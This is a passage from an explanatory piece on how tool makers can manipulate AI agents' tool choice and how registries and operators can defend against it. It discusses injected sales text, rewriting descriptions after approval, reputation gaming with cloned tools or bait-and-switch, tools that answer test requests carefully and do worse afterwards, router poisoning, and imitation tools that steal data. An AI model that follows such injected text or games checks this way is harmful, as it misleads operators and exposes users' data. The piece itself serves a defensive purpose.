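Warning the agent doesn't help much either. In *Advertising to Agents*, a warning in the agent's instructions changed the behaviour of only one of five models. Shi and colleagues tried StruQ, which trains a model to ignore commands in outside text, but in one test the agent still chose their tool 99.7% of the time.

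*Advertising to Agents* instead recommends changing what the agent sees. Registries should list each tool's capabilities and limits in fixed fields, hide the maker's sales text from the agent, and put the entries in random order. A maker can still enter false information in a field, but software can test a claim like "forecasts up to 14 days ahead", which it can't do with "world-class". Models would still prefer the first position, but random order gives every tool an equal chance of being there.

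A registry should also recheck an entry whenever it changes. Shi and colleagues note that a tool maker can rewrite a description after the agent has approved the tool, so an agent that checks only once may later rely on a description that nobody has reviewed.

### Choosing by past results

An agent can also choose tools by reputation, a record of how well each one has done. The survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025) describes agents that try a tool, check the result, and store the combinations of tool and task that worked. A maker can quickly rewrite the tool's description, but can improve a record kept by the agent's operator only by delivering results that the operator counts as successes.

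The record is only as reliable as the test of success. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) describes a way to choose tools without graded answers. The method removes one tool at a time from past requests and measures how much less likely the agent's own answer becomes. It then combines the results for each kind of task and keeps the most useful tools for later requests. This identifies tools that influence the answer, whether or not the answer is right. If a weather tool reports the wrong temperature and the agent repeats it, removing the tool would make that answer much less likely, so the method would rate the tool as useful despite the error.

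Reputation also takes time to build. If an established tool succeeds 80% of the time and a new one 90%, the operator needs about 100 graded calls to each before the ten-point difference is twice its standard error. An operator that handles 1,000 suitable requests a day and reserves 2% of them for new tools can give a single newcomer 100 calls in five days. Twenty newcomers sharing the same 2% would need 100 days to get 100 calls each. A maker could exploit this by publishing many copies of a bad tool, since each copy would get a share of the trial calls.

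A registry could shorten the wait by running 100 test requests on each new tool before listing it, which would cost one dollar at a cent per call. This works best where software can check the answer, such as an address or a currency conversion. But a tool that recognised the test requests could answer them carefully and do worse afterwards, so some of the checks should look like ordinary traffic.

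A dishonest maker can also build a good reputation for a tool and then swap in a worse one. Suppose a tool has succeeded in 900 of 1,000 calls when its maker replaces it with a version that always fails. If the operator averages over the tool's whole history, its rating doesn't fall to 80% until 125 calls have failed. If the operator counts only the latest 100 calls, about 11 failures are enough. The shorter record is noisier, with a standard error of three percentage points instead of one, so the operator will sometimes demote a good tool after a run of bad luck. The operator could also catch the switch by starting a new record whenever the tool's code changes, but can't always see changes to a tool that runs on someone else's computers.

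A tool's track record has to be tied to a verified maker as well as a name. In Sneh and colleagues' experiments, the language model revising a tool's entry sometimes copied a competitor's name when its revisions failed to win more requests. The software rejected duplicate names, but a registry that allowed them could let an imitation inherit the genuine tool's reputation.

Outsiders can also poison past results if they can influence how the operator collects them. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* warns that someone who can send many queries and observe where they go may be able to bias a router that retrains on its own traffic. A tool maker could similarly pose as many users who send easy requests and report being satisfied. Operators can make this harder by independently grading a random sample and limiting how much any one account can affect a rating.

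Reputation doesn't protect against an imitation tool that does its job perfectly while copying the user's data, because every call would count as a success. Preventing the theft requires limiting what the tool can access. For example, a weather tool needs the name of a city, and if the agent sends nothing else, the tool has little to steal.
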